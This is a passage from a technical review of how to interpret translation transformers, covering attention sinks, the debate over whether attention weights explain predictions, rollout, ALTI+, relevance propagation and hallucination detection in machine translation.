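| Swahili | 16.5% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Tokens without content receive 83 to 91% of the attention, and content tokens receive the remaining 9 to 17%. (A later passage in the paper gives the content tokens' share as 30 to 35%, which conflicts with these figures.) The source sentences average 22 tokens, so an even split would give the end token less than 5%. The target language makes little difference. When 200 of the English sentences were translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17 to 20% of the attention.

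Mutisya and Mugane correct for this by setting the weights of all non-content tokens to zero and dividing the rest by their sum:

a*_j = a_j·m_j / Σ_i a_i·m_i

The mask m_j is 1 for content tokens and 0 for all others. Suppose the end token, a language tag and a comma have weights of 0.83, 0.02 and 0.03, and three words have weights of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Filtering removes the first three weights and rescales the words' weights to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so that they sum to 1. Mutisya and Mugane filter the weights separately for every head, layer and translated token before averaging them.

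The filter made attention more even, as measured by the cosine similarity between a sentence's average weights and a perfectly even split. (The paper calls this measure "similarity", but it does not measure translation quality.) Evenness rose from 36.7% to 70.7% when the decoder continued from a reference translation, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it continued from its own output. The gap between the two conditions grew from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points.

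Much of the rise in evenness follows arithmetically from removing the end token. If one of 22 tokens holds 83% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, evenness is about 26%, and removing that token raises it to 100%. The rise confirms that the end token dominated the raw averages, but it does not show that the filtered weights are more faithful. Mutisya and Mugane also describe attention as more diffuse when the model continues from its own output, but the lower evenness in that case means that attention is more concentrated.

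The comparison of the four languages after filtering is harder to use because it relies partly on entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits. A distribution over 22 tokens can't have an entropy above about 4.5 bits, so these values must describe something other than the spread of attention over one sentence.

Filtering also discards the words' total share of attention. A step at which the words held 2% of the attention looks the same afterwards as one at which they held 90%, because both totals are scaled up to 1. Filtering also rests on the assumption that punctuation doesn't matter, although He and colleagues found that it received more than its share of importance in English-to-Japanese translation.

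### High weights on near-zero vectors

The attention on the end token serves some purpose. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a six-layer transformer to translate German into English. In every head they examined, the end token's value vector had a length of almost zero. They trained the model five times from different random starting points, and each time a token at the end of the sentence had a value vector like this, although in one run it was the final full stop instead of the end token.

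In each decoder layer, the cross-attention output is added to a vector that carries information about the translation so far. If most of the weight falls on an empty token, the layer adds almost nothing from the source, and the next word depends mainly on the words already written. In one test sentence, the model put high weights on the final source tokens when it predicted "gentlemen" after "ladies and", where the next word can be predicted with little information from the source.

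The pattern held across parts of speech. The final tokens received more than half of the attention for 49% of adpositions (words such as "of" and "for") and 34% of particles, but for only 7% of numerals and 5% of auxiliary verbs. A translator can often guess a preposition from the English context but can rarely guess a number that way.

A weight of 0.8 on the end token therefore indicates that this head is taking little from the source at this step. It does not mean that the end token accounts for 80% of the prediction, because the token's value vector is near zero. Mutisya and Mugane suggest that the end token plays the same role in NLLB-200, but they report only weights, so whether its value vectors are also near zero in that model remains to be checked.

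### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. In BERT, the sinks are markers such as the one that separates two sentences. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads of some widely used models. In image transformers, sinks are typically patches of plain background.

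The usual explanation for large attention weights on tokens with near-zero value vectors is that a head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Putting the weight on such a token minimizes the head's effect on the output.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks can't be solved without an attention sink. The proof uses a task in which a sequence begins with a start token that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo chose this task because some heads in real models behave similarly. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

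The theorem for a single layer of softmax attention concerns the worst error the model makes. As this error approaches zero, the weight on the start token at all non-trigger positions must approach 1, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that at some non-trigger position, a fixed part of the weight falls on ordinary tokens instead.
2. The output there must be close to zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be close to zero.
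3. These tokens then add almost nothing at the trigger position either, where the average has to include their content.
4. Take two sequences that differ only in one such token. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own vector they contain. At least one of them must be wrong.

Only the start token can have an empty value vector without hurting performance, because the task doesn't depend on its content. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves the weaker result that at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position.

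The sink is unnecessary when attention weights don't have to sum to one. ReLU attention sets negative match scores to zero and divides by the number of positions instead of the sum of the scores, so all the weights can be zero at once. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on the start token. Results from small trained models matched the theorems. At every non-trigger position, the single-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start token, while the ReLU model put almost none there. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head had no sink while others did.

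The proof covers an artificial task and attention within a single sequence, so it applies to NLLB-200 only by analogy. Sinks also have causes other than the total. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that, in very small models, changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink while the softmax architecture stayed the same. This is compatible with the proof, which shows only that softmax needs a sink for certain tasks.

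A sink can have a large absolute influence even though it contributes almost nothing to the head's output. In the "das Haus" example, removing the end token leaves the two words with weights of 0.5 each, and the length of the head's output rises from 0.64 to 3.0. The same thing happens in real models. Rizwan and colleagues recount an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who dropped the first few tokens of a long text from a language model's memory. The model's predictions collapsed, and keeping four of those tokens restored them. Leave-one-out would rank such a token very high, while a division of the head's output would rank it near the bottom. Both rankings would be right, because the token adds little to the output itself but keeps weight away from the other tokens.

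### What gating changes

Another way to let a head stay silent is to keep softmax and add a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token x:

z′ = z ⊙ sigmoid(x·W)

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of z has its own gate, like the output gate of an LSTM. When a head's output isn't useful, its gates can close, so the head no longer has to attend to an empty token.

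Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants in language models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. In the model they examined for sinks, the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention without gates and 4.8% with them. In the layer with the strongest sink, its share fell from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better and trained more stably. The effect may depend on scale, because Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce it in models of about one million parameters.

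Gated weights are easier to read because they no longer concentrate on an empty token, the sink. But they still add up to 1, and a token with a weight of 0.8 contributes little if the gate is nearly closed. How much the head contributes now depends on the gate instead of the sink's weight, and a heatmap of the weights doesn't show the gate. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the recent model Kimi K3 uses gated attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 have no softmax weights to inspect.

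### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention weights concerned older and simpler models, in which an LSTM processed a text in both directions, a single attention layer combined its outputs, and a classifier made a decision from the result. Users would then highlight the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the decision.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in two ways. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with gradients was 0.37 to 0.40 on film reviews, but only 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. The correlations with leave-one-out were similar or lower.

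The low correlations seem to come from the LSTM, which spreads information from each word over its neighbours. The weight on "waste" is a weight on the LSTM's output at that position, which also reflects other words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same datasets. A relative measure need not rank words in the same order as an absolute one, as the two investments showed, but given this rise, that can't be the main reason for the low correlations.

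In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model had attended mostly to "waste". They found alternative weights that put the attention on "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave almost the same output. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the answer and moving attention away from them changed it.

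In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often point to the same class, so any one of them is enough.

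They then removed inputs one at a time until the decision changed. Ranking the inputs by the gradient with respect to each weight usually changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking them by the weight itself. In every model whose encoder mixes neighbouring words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight ranking did. In models without such an encoder, the weight ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result.

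In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the experiment with alternative weights. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand don't belong to any model. They also argued that attention might provide one explanation among several, in which case finding a second does not refute the first.

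They also showed that some of the test cases were poor. When they forced the model to give every word the same weight, its F1 score on the two news datasets fell by less than 0.01. If the model doesn't need attention, it is no surprise that changing the weights has no effect. On the diabetes records, however, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for alternative weights that belong to a trained model. They trained an adversary, a second LSTM, to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible, and it partly succeeded. On long film reviews, the adversary's F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average distance between their weights was 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. This distance was smaller than in Jain and Wallace's experiment, where the weights could change freely for each text.

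Finally, they passed the weights to a classifier that processes each word without its context, to test whether the weights mark useful words. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
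| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary attention weights are clearly not arbitrary. The LSTM's weights helped the classifier more than the weights it learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia records.

But a word can be useful for the task without this LSTM having relied on it, so the result is little evidence of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, and say that their adversarial models should make anyone who wants a faithful explanation cautious. The critics have the stronger argument about faithfulness, at least for recurrent classifiers.

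The experiments with changed weights are also easy to over-interpret. If the LSTM's outputs at two positions are identical, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give exactly the same mixture. The result stays the same because the two positions are interchangeable, as in the "either suffices" case, so it would be wrong to conclude that neither matters.

*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova later asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute and presents the most-attended sentences of a court case as an explanation. It then removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible use of attention,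 since the weights are used only to select candidate sentences, which are then tested by removal.

### Two repairs: vector lengths and rollout

To account for empty value vectors, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes scoring each input by the length of its weighted vector, ‖α·f(x)‖, where f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. This is essentially the last column of the "das Haus" table. The lengths have no fixed total, so they can all be small when a head takes little from the source. But they ignore direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both score high even though they cancel out in the sum.

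Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this repair on word alignment, the task of linking each translated word to its corresponding source word. They compared the links with those of human annotators using the alignment error rate, where 0 is perfect. The weights at each step can be matched with either the word the decoder has just received or the one it is about to predict.

| Method | Word just received | Word about to be predicted |
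|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Length of the weighted vector | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Attention weights, final tokens masked | 23.5 | 39.3 |
| Final tokens masked, influential heads count more | 22.1 | 38.5 |

GIZA++, a word alignment program, has an alignment error rate of 21.0. Using vector lengths improved alignment, but masking the final tokens improved it slightly more. Even when the decoder makes little use of the source, the remaining attention tends to fall on the right word.

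Rollout addresses a different weakness, namely that a weight in a late layer refers to a vector that already mixes many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it, and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out the calculation. In each layer, rollout averages the matrix of attention weights A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

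Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

It then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Suppose a text has two tokens. After averaging with the identity, position 1 in layer 2 draws 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from position 2. In layer 1, position 1 draws 0.6 from the first token, and position 2 draws 0.2 from it. The first token's share is the sum over both routes, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the second token's is 0.52.

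The shares still add up to 1, so rollout remains a relative measure. It still ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so a token that carries little information but receives much of the attention in each layer keeps a large share at the end. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which may not suit a given layer.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. Both methods correlated better than raw attention with gradients and with the effect of blanking tokens. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that this evaluation depended on the same BERT model the methods were meant to explain, and that raw attention was the only other attribution method in the comparison.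 Later deletion tests, which compared rollout with relevance propagation, are more informative.

### Gradient saliency for word alignment

Neither repair removes a limitation that Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. The decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word, so two candidates for that word have the same weights even if they translate different source words. A gradient, by contrast, is computed for one particular output, so each candidate gets its own scores.

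Ding and colleagues trained three kinds of translation model and compared attention with gradient scores. They made each model produce the human reference translation to compare its alignments with human ones. The table shows the error rates for German-to-English translation. The unsigned gradient is the average absolute derivative, and SmoothGrad again uses 30 noisy copies.

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
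|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Unsigned gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Unsigned gradient, SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| SmoothGrad × input | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

On the transformer, gradient × input was far worse than attention, and the unsigned gradient was only slightly better. Averaging over noisy inputs roughly halved the error of gradient × input and made both gradient measures much more accurate than attention. Ding and colleagues conclude that the transformer is so nonlinear that little can be inferred about larger changes from the derivative at a single point. Averaging the attention weights in the same way made them slightly worse here, so the benefit doesn't come from the noise alone.

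SmoothGrad had been tuned on 30 of the 508 German–English test sentences, but the result doesn't depend on this tuning. For translation from French to English, where no tuning was done, the transformer's error rate was 48.7 with attention and 25.9 with SmoothGrad × input.

The sign mattered more in the other two models. In one sentence, the German word "nur" ("only") has no counterpart in the human reference translation, yet the convolutional model's unsigned gradient gave it a high score for the English word "should". The signed score was strongly negative, so "nur" had counted against "should".

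Much of attention's disadvantage probably comes from the sink. With the final tokens masked, attention weights in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's study had an error rate of 39.3 on the same German–English test set, not far from the 36.4 of SmoothGrad × input. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies took the weights from different layers.

Word alignment is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Human annotators link "gentlemen" to a German word because the two correspond, whether or not the model used that word. If the model predicted "gentlemen" from "ladies and", a faithful method should give every source word a low score, and its top-ranked word may well count as an error. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods and suggest subject–verb agreement instead, which Ding and Koehn took up two years later.

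## How much a translation model relies on the source and on its own output

A translation model writes one token at a time, basing each on the source sentence and on the prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. Cross-attention weights don't measure the balance between the two, because they always add up to 1 over the source tokens, even when the model predicts "gentlemen" mainly from "ladies and". The balance matters because translation models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent text unrelated to the source. A common explanation is that a hallucinating model has stopped using the source and is only continuing its own output.

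### Switching off the source

Ma, Li and Koehn (2018), in *An Analysis of Source Context Dependency in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the influence of the source by removing it. They ran two copies of a recurrent decoder side by side on German-to-English translation. Both had the same parameters and received the same previous words, but in the second copy, zeros replaced the vector that attention extracts from the source. Each copy kept its own hidden state, because a state taken from the first copy would already contain information about the source.

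The score for each translated word is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two copies' predictions, summed over every word w in the vocabulary:

D = Σ_w P_main(w) × ln( P_main(w) / P_second(w) )

D is 0 when the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose there are only two candidate words and the main copy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the second copy gives 0.5 and 0.5, D is 0.37. If it gives 0.1 and 0.9, D is 1.76. D is in effect leave-one-out applied to the whole source at once. It is an absolute measure, so a similar score for the prefix could be high or low regardless of the source's score.

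The scores were mostly plausible, with low ones for prepositions and particles and high ones for numbers. In "electronics", which the model wrote in two pieces, "electr" depended heavily on the source and "onics" hardly at all. Ma and colleagues also trained five models on one kind of text each: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Every model had its highest average score on the kind of text it was trained on. The Koran model averaged 3.14 on the Koran and at most 2.02 elsewhere, which fits the idea that models neglect the source when the text is unfamiliar.

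Comparing different models is harder, because a model can be strongly influenced by the source without using it well. The law model's divergence averaged 3.38 on the Koran, where its translations were almost worthless (a BLEU score of 1.3). The subtitle model's averaged only 1.49 on subtitles, which it translated far better (25.9). Part of the divergence may also come from the weakness of the second copy, which was not trained to work without a source. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 44 to 104 on four of the datasets, compared with 19 to 31 for an LSTM trained as a language model.

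A low score is also ambiguous. After "New", both copies may predict "York" with near certainty, even though only the main copy read "New York" in the source. Either the source or the preceding output is enough to predict the word, so removing one barely changes the prediction.

### Dividing the prediction

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) raised this objection to the two-decoder method in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* and proposed relevance propagation instead. They argue that comparing the source with the prefix requires a relative measure, "the proportion of each token's influence", but that most methods give only an absolute one, an abstract quantity that reflects importance.

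They used a version of LRP called the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative inputs separately. As in the ε-rule, z_ij is what unit i sends to unit j, and R_j is the relevance of unit j:

R_{i←j} = R_j × ( α × z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β × z⁻_ij / z⁻_j ), where α + β = 1

z⁺_ij equals z_ij if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and z⁺_j is the sum of all the positive inputs to unit j, including the bias if it is positive. The terms with a minus sign are defined the same way for negative inputs. Voita and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, so only positive inputs receive relevance.

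In the earlier ε-rule example, a unit with a relevance of 10 received 6 from one word, −2 from another and 1 from its bias. The table shows how each rule divides the 10.

| Rule | First word (6) | Second word (−2) | Bias (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ignoring ε | 12 | −4 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1 and β = 0 | 8.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
| αβ-rule, α = β = ½ | 4.3 | 5 | 0.7 |

Some operations in a transformer are not simple sums. Softmax is one, and layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, is another. For these, Voita and colleagues approximate the operation f by a first-order Taylor expansion around zero, which gives each of its n inputs a term that the αβ-rule can use:

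z_i = f(0)/n + (∂f/∂x_i) × x_i

The derivative is evaluated at the actual input. In the attention example, the softmax gave the first token a weight of 0.67 for match scores of 2, 1 and 0. With all scores at zero, that weight would be 1/3, so each of the three scores gets a constant of 1/9. Adding each score's derivative term to its constant gives 0.56, −0.05 and 0.11. The αβ-rule then assigns 83% of the relevance to the first score, none to the second and 17% to the third, whose share comes entirely from the constant.

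The second term of the formula is gradient × input for a single operation, so the method contains an absolute measure. In the example, the approximation gives three terms that add up to 0.62 instead of 0.67, but the αβ-rule still preserves the total because it divides by the sum of the positive terms.

The calculation begins with the highest logit at the output, which means that evidence raising every word's logit equally also counts. Relevance passes down through the decoder, and at every layer some of it leaks through cross-attention to the encoder's final vectors. The method collects what has leaked and passes it down through the encoder to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix. Voita and colleagues set the total to 1 at every step:

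source share + prefix share = 1

For the first word, the prefix is empty and the source share is 1 by definition.

### What changes the balance

Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French transformers on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs from WMT14, a public collection of translations. They averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. They also computed the entropy of the source tokens' shares, which is low when a few tokens have most of the relevance.

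The source share fell as a translation progressed, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. The shares of individual source tokens became more even over about the first two thirds of the translation, then more concentrated. They were very even for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, perhaps because the decision to stop depends on the whole sentence.

In the next experiment, Voita and colleagues replaced the correct prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence. The source share fell sharply at every position, even when that prefix was a single token. The model seemed to continue the wrong sentence instead of returning to the source.

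This weakness may come from exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In ordinary training the prefix always comes from a correct human translation, but in use it is the model's own output, including any mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by having the model produce several candidate translations and lowering their average error, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A remedy that needs less computation is to replace 10% of the target words with random ones during training, so that the model learns not to rely completely on the prefix.

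| Change | Source share | Shares of individual source tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix written by the model, not a human | Higher | More concentrated |
| Prefix from an unrelated sentence | Much lower | Even at almost all positions |
| Minimum risk training | Higher | More concentrated |
| Random words on the target side in training | Higher | More even |
| Random words on the source side in training | Little change; lower after an unrelated prefix | More even |
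| More training data | Higher | More concentrated |

Both kinds of random replacement add noise, but after an unrelated prefix the source share moved in opposite directions, depending on which text the replacement had made less reliable in training. A score that only reacted to noise would not show this difference.

The shares also changed direction during training. At first, the source share fell and both sets of shares became more concentrated. Then all three trends reversed. In a third, much slower stage, the source share began to fall again, but little else changed. Training on 20 million sentence pairs added a fourth stage, in which the shares slowly became more concentrated again. After about 20,000 batches, the model trained on a million pairs already distributed its relevance almost as it would at the end of training.

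### What the proportions depend on

Voita and colleagues describe LRP's conservation principle as unique, but integrated gradients and Shapley values also divide a fixed total, and a researcher could add up either method's scores separately for the source and the prefix. Earlier, He and colleagues had applied integrated gradients to translation, but only to the source words. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, repeat the contrast and list He and colleagues' study among those that measure "absolute influence". By the definition used here, that study measures relative influence.

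With β set to 0, the αβ-rule gives shares between 0 and 1 because it discards negative evidence. Methods that keep negative evidence can give one side more than 100% of the total and the other less than zero, as happened with "brilliant" and "boring". Under the αβ-rule with this setting, any evidence in the prefix against the chosen word counts as zero.

Voita and colleagues also chose β informally. They looked at heatmaps and found that α = β = ½ did not produce reasonable patterns. This may be because that setting gives the opposing word more relevance than the supporting one, as in the table above. But a pattern can look reasonable to a researcher without being faithful to the model.

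Setting every total to 1 also removes the size of the logit, so the source share can fall when the prefix gains relevance, even if the source's own relevance hasn't changed.

A related problem is that the source share depends on length. If every token had the same relevance, a source of 20 tokens would have 95% of the total when the prefix had one token and 48% when it had 22. Some decline in the source share during a translation is therefore expected even if the model treats each token the same way throughout.

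Voita and colleagues say they had to fix the lengths to make reliable comparisons, and they found the same patterns with sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens. Fixed lengths make it fair to compare two models, or two kinds of prefix, at the same position, but the prefix still grows within a sentence. The findings about unrelated prefixes, training methods and data are therefore stronger evidence about the model than the fall in source influence during translation.

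A single token's relevance must also be corrected for sentence length. A token with 10% of the source's relevance has half the average share in a five-token sentence and four times the average in a 40-token one. Xu and colleagues multiply each token's share by the number of source tokens, so the average is always 1.

Given these dependencies, Voita and colleagues are sensible to interpret trends rather than claim that a model draws, say, 70% of a word from the source. They also avoid conclusions about single predictions, where LRP can be inaccurate and may underestimate small contributions.

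### ALTI: shares from distances

A second way to obtain shares modifies rollout, which multiplies attention matrices from layer to layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduces ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which keeps the multiplication but replaces the attention weights with better estimates of what each token adds.

Apart from a constant, the output y of an attention block at one position is a sum of vectors T_j, one for each input position j. Each T_j includes the attention weight, the value vector and the effect of layer normalization, and the position's own vector also includes the residual connection. ALTI scores each vector by how close it is to the output:

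c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_k‖)

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. This sum is less sensitive than ordinary length to the few very large entries common in transformers.

Suppose three vectors, (5, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, 0), add up to y = (4, 2). Measured by the sum of absolute coordinates, y has size 6, and the vectors' distances from it are 2, 4 and 8. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 4, 2 and −2. ALTI sets the negative number to 0, so the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. Ranking by Euclidean length would put the third vector above the second, even though the third points away from the output. Like the αβ-rule with β = 0, ALTI ignores negative contributions.

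ALTI did well in deletion tests. On four datasets with BERT, deleting its top-ranked tokens lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.26 to 0.37, compared with 0.11 to 0.32 for integrated gradients, 0.08 to 0.28 for gradient length and 0.07 to 0.11 for rollout. The tests did not include LRP.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) extended the method to translation models as ALTI+ in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. In cross-attention, the residual connection carries the information from the prefix, so the shares are divided between it and the encoder's vectors. Suppose every position in the first decoder layer gets 40% of its influence from the source. If the second layer gets 30% directly from the source and 70% from the first layer's vectors, its source share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%.

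ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer and the final step that turns the decoder's last vector into logits. Because it omits that final step, it gives the same shares for every candidate word, whereas LRP starts from one particular logit.

Both methods show that the source share falls when researchers disturb the prefix. Ferrando and colleagues inserted a token for an unknown word into the prefix of a German-to-English model and selected the cases where a reasonable translation turned into an almost completely different one. In these cases, the model largely ignored the source. In a multilingual model, the source share was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data may affect the model much like a disturbed one.

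Studies disagree about how much the token that ends the source sentence contributes. Voita and colleagues found that it had more relevance than any other source token. Using the same rule on English-to-Chinese translation, Xu and colleagues found that it received about 11% of the source relevance in sentences of 30 tokens, roughly three times an even share. ALTI+ assigned it almost no influence in cross-attention. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the more attention this token received, the more the layer drew on the prefix, as expected of an attention sink.

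One possible reason for the disagreement is that LRP passes relevance through the softmax to the match scores, so a token can get credit for its effect on the attention weights. ALTI+ treats these weights as fixed and counts only the vectors they multiply. The languages also differ, and the LRP figures cover the whole network.

### Detecting hallucinated translations

If models ignore the source when they hallucinate, a low source share should reveal a hallucination without a reference translation. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, using hallucinations that had not been deliberately induced. They used 3,415 German-to-English translations that other researchers had flagged as suspicious from a set of 1.8 million. Human annotators had marked 323 of them as hallucinations, some fully and others only partly detached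 from the source.

Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all the words of each translation, using ALTI+ because LRP takes more computation. The table compares this average with the average log-probability the model gave its own words, and with two separate models: COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality, and LaBSE, which compares the meanings of sentences in different languages. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing scores 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector flags enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

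| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

For fully detached translations, the source share was more than twice as precise as log-probability and almost as good as LaBSE. For all hallucinations together, it was a poor detector at this level of recall. Flagging every translation in the dataset would give a precision of 9.5%. Dale and colleagues think the averaging explains the poor result, because a half-correct translation has many words with a normal source share.

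They also used the source share to repair translations. The model produced ten alternatives for each of 200 sentences, and they kept the one with the highest source share. Human annotators judged 49% of the translations correct, up from 20%. Choosing with LaBSE instead gave 56%.

Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the source share. They made an English-to-Chinese model hallucinate by misspelling or capitalizing words in the source, or by inserting a token at the beginning, and collected 2,200 pairs of normal and hallucinated translations. With the αβ-rule and the same settings as Voita and colleagues, the source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations. Xu and colleagues suspect that the earlier result came from the artificial prefixes, since a model given half of an unrelated sentence is likely to rely on it.

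The two studies used different attribution methods, different languages and different ways of finding hallucinations, so it is unclear which difference matters. Together they show that a model can produce output that doesn't reflect the meaning of the source even when the source tokens have a large share of the relevance.

The pattern of relevance within the source did separate hallucinations from normal translations. In hallucinations, a few source tokens had most of the relevance, and they were nearly the same tokens for every translated word, whereas in a normal translation the important tokens change as the model moves through the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured how much the pattern changed by comparing the relevance scores for neighbouring stretches of the translation. They fed the result, along with the scores of some tokens at the beginning and end of the source, to a classifier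 with fewer than 400 parameters.

The classifier was trained on provoked hallucinations and tested on natural ones. Its AUC was 91.4 for German to English and 96.5 for English to Chinese, compared with only 70.1 and 68.6 when it used attention weights instead of relevance. Removing the measure of how little the pattern changed lowered the relevance version's AUC to 76.6 and 80.0, but removing the scores of individual tokens made almost no difference. These are good results, though hallucinations made up 27 to 45% of the test data and are much rarer in normal use. In a test on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations that the classifier ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations.

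The source share did less well in a broader test of hallucination detection. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) collected annotated translations by NLLB-200 in 18 directions, including to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Among the detectors that use only the translation model, log-probability was the most reliable for hallucinations, and ALTI+ lost the advantage it had shown on one German-to-English model. A detector based on unusual attention patterns performed close to chance.

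ALTI+ was more useful for detecting omissions, where the translation leaves out part of the source. Dale and colleagues measured how much the model used each source token, on average, over the whole translation, and this was the best method in the comparison. An omission leaves particular source tokens with little influence, which is easy to miss in the overall balance between source and prefix.

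### Raising the share of images and sounds

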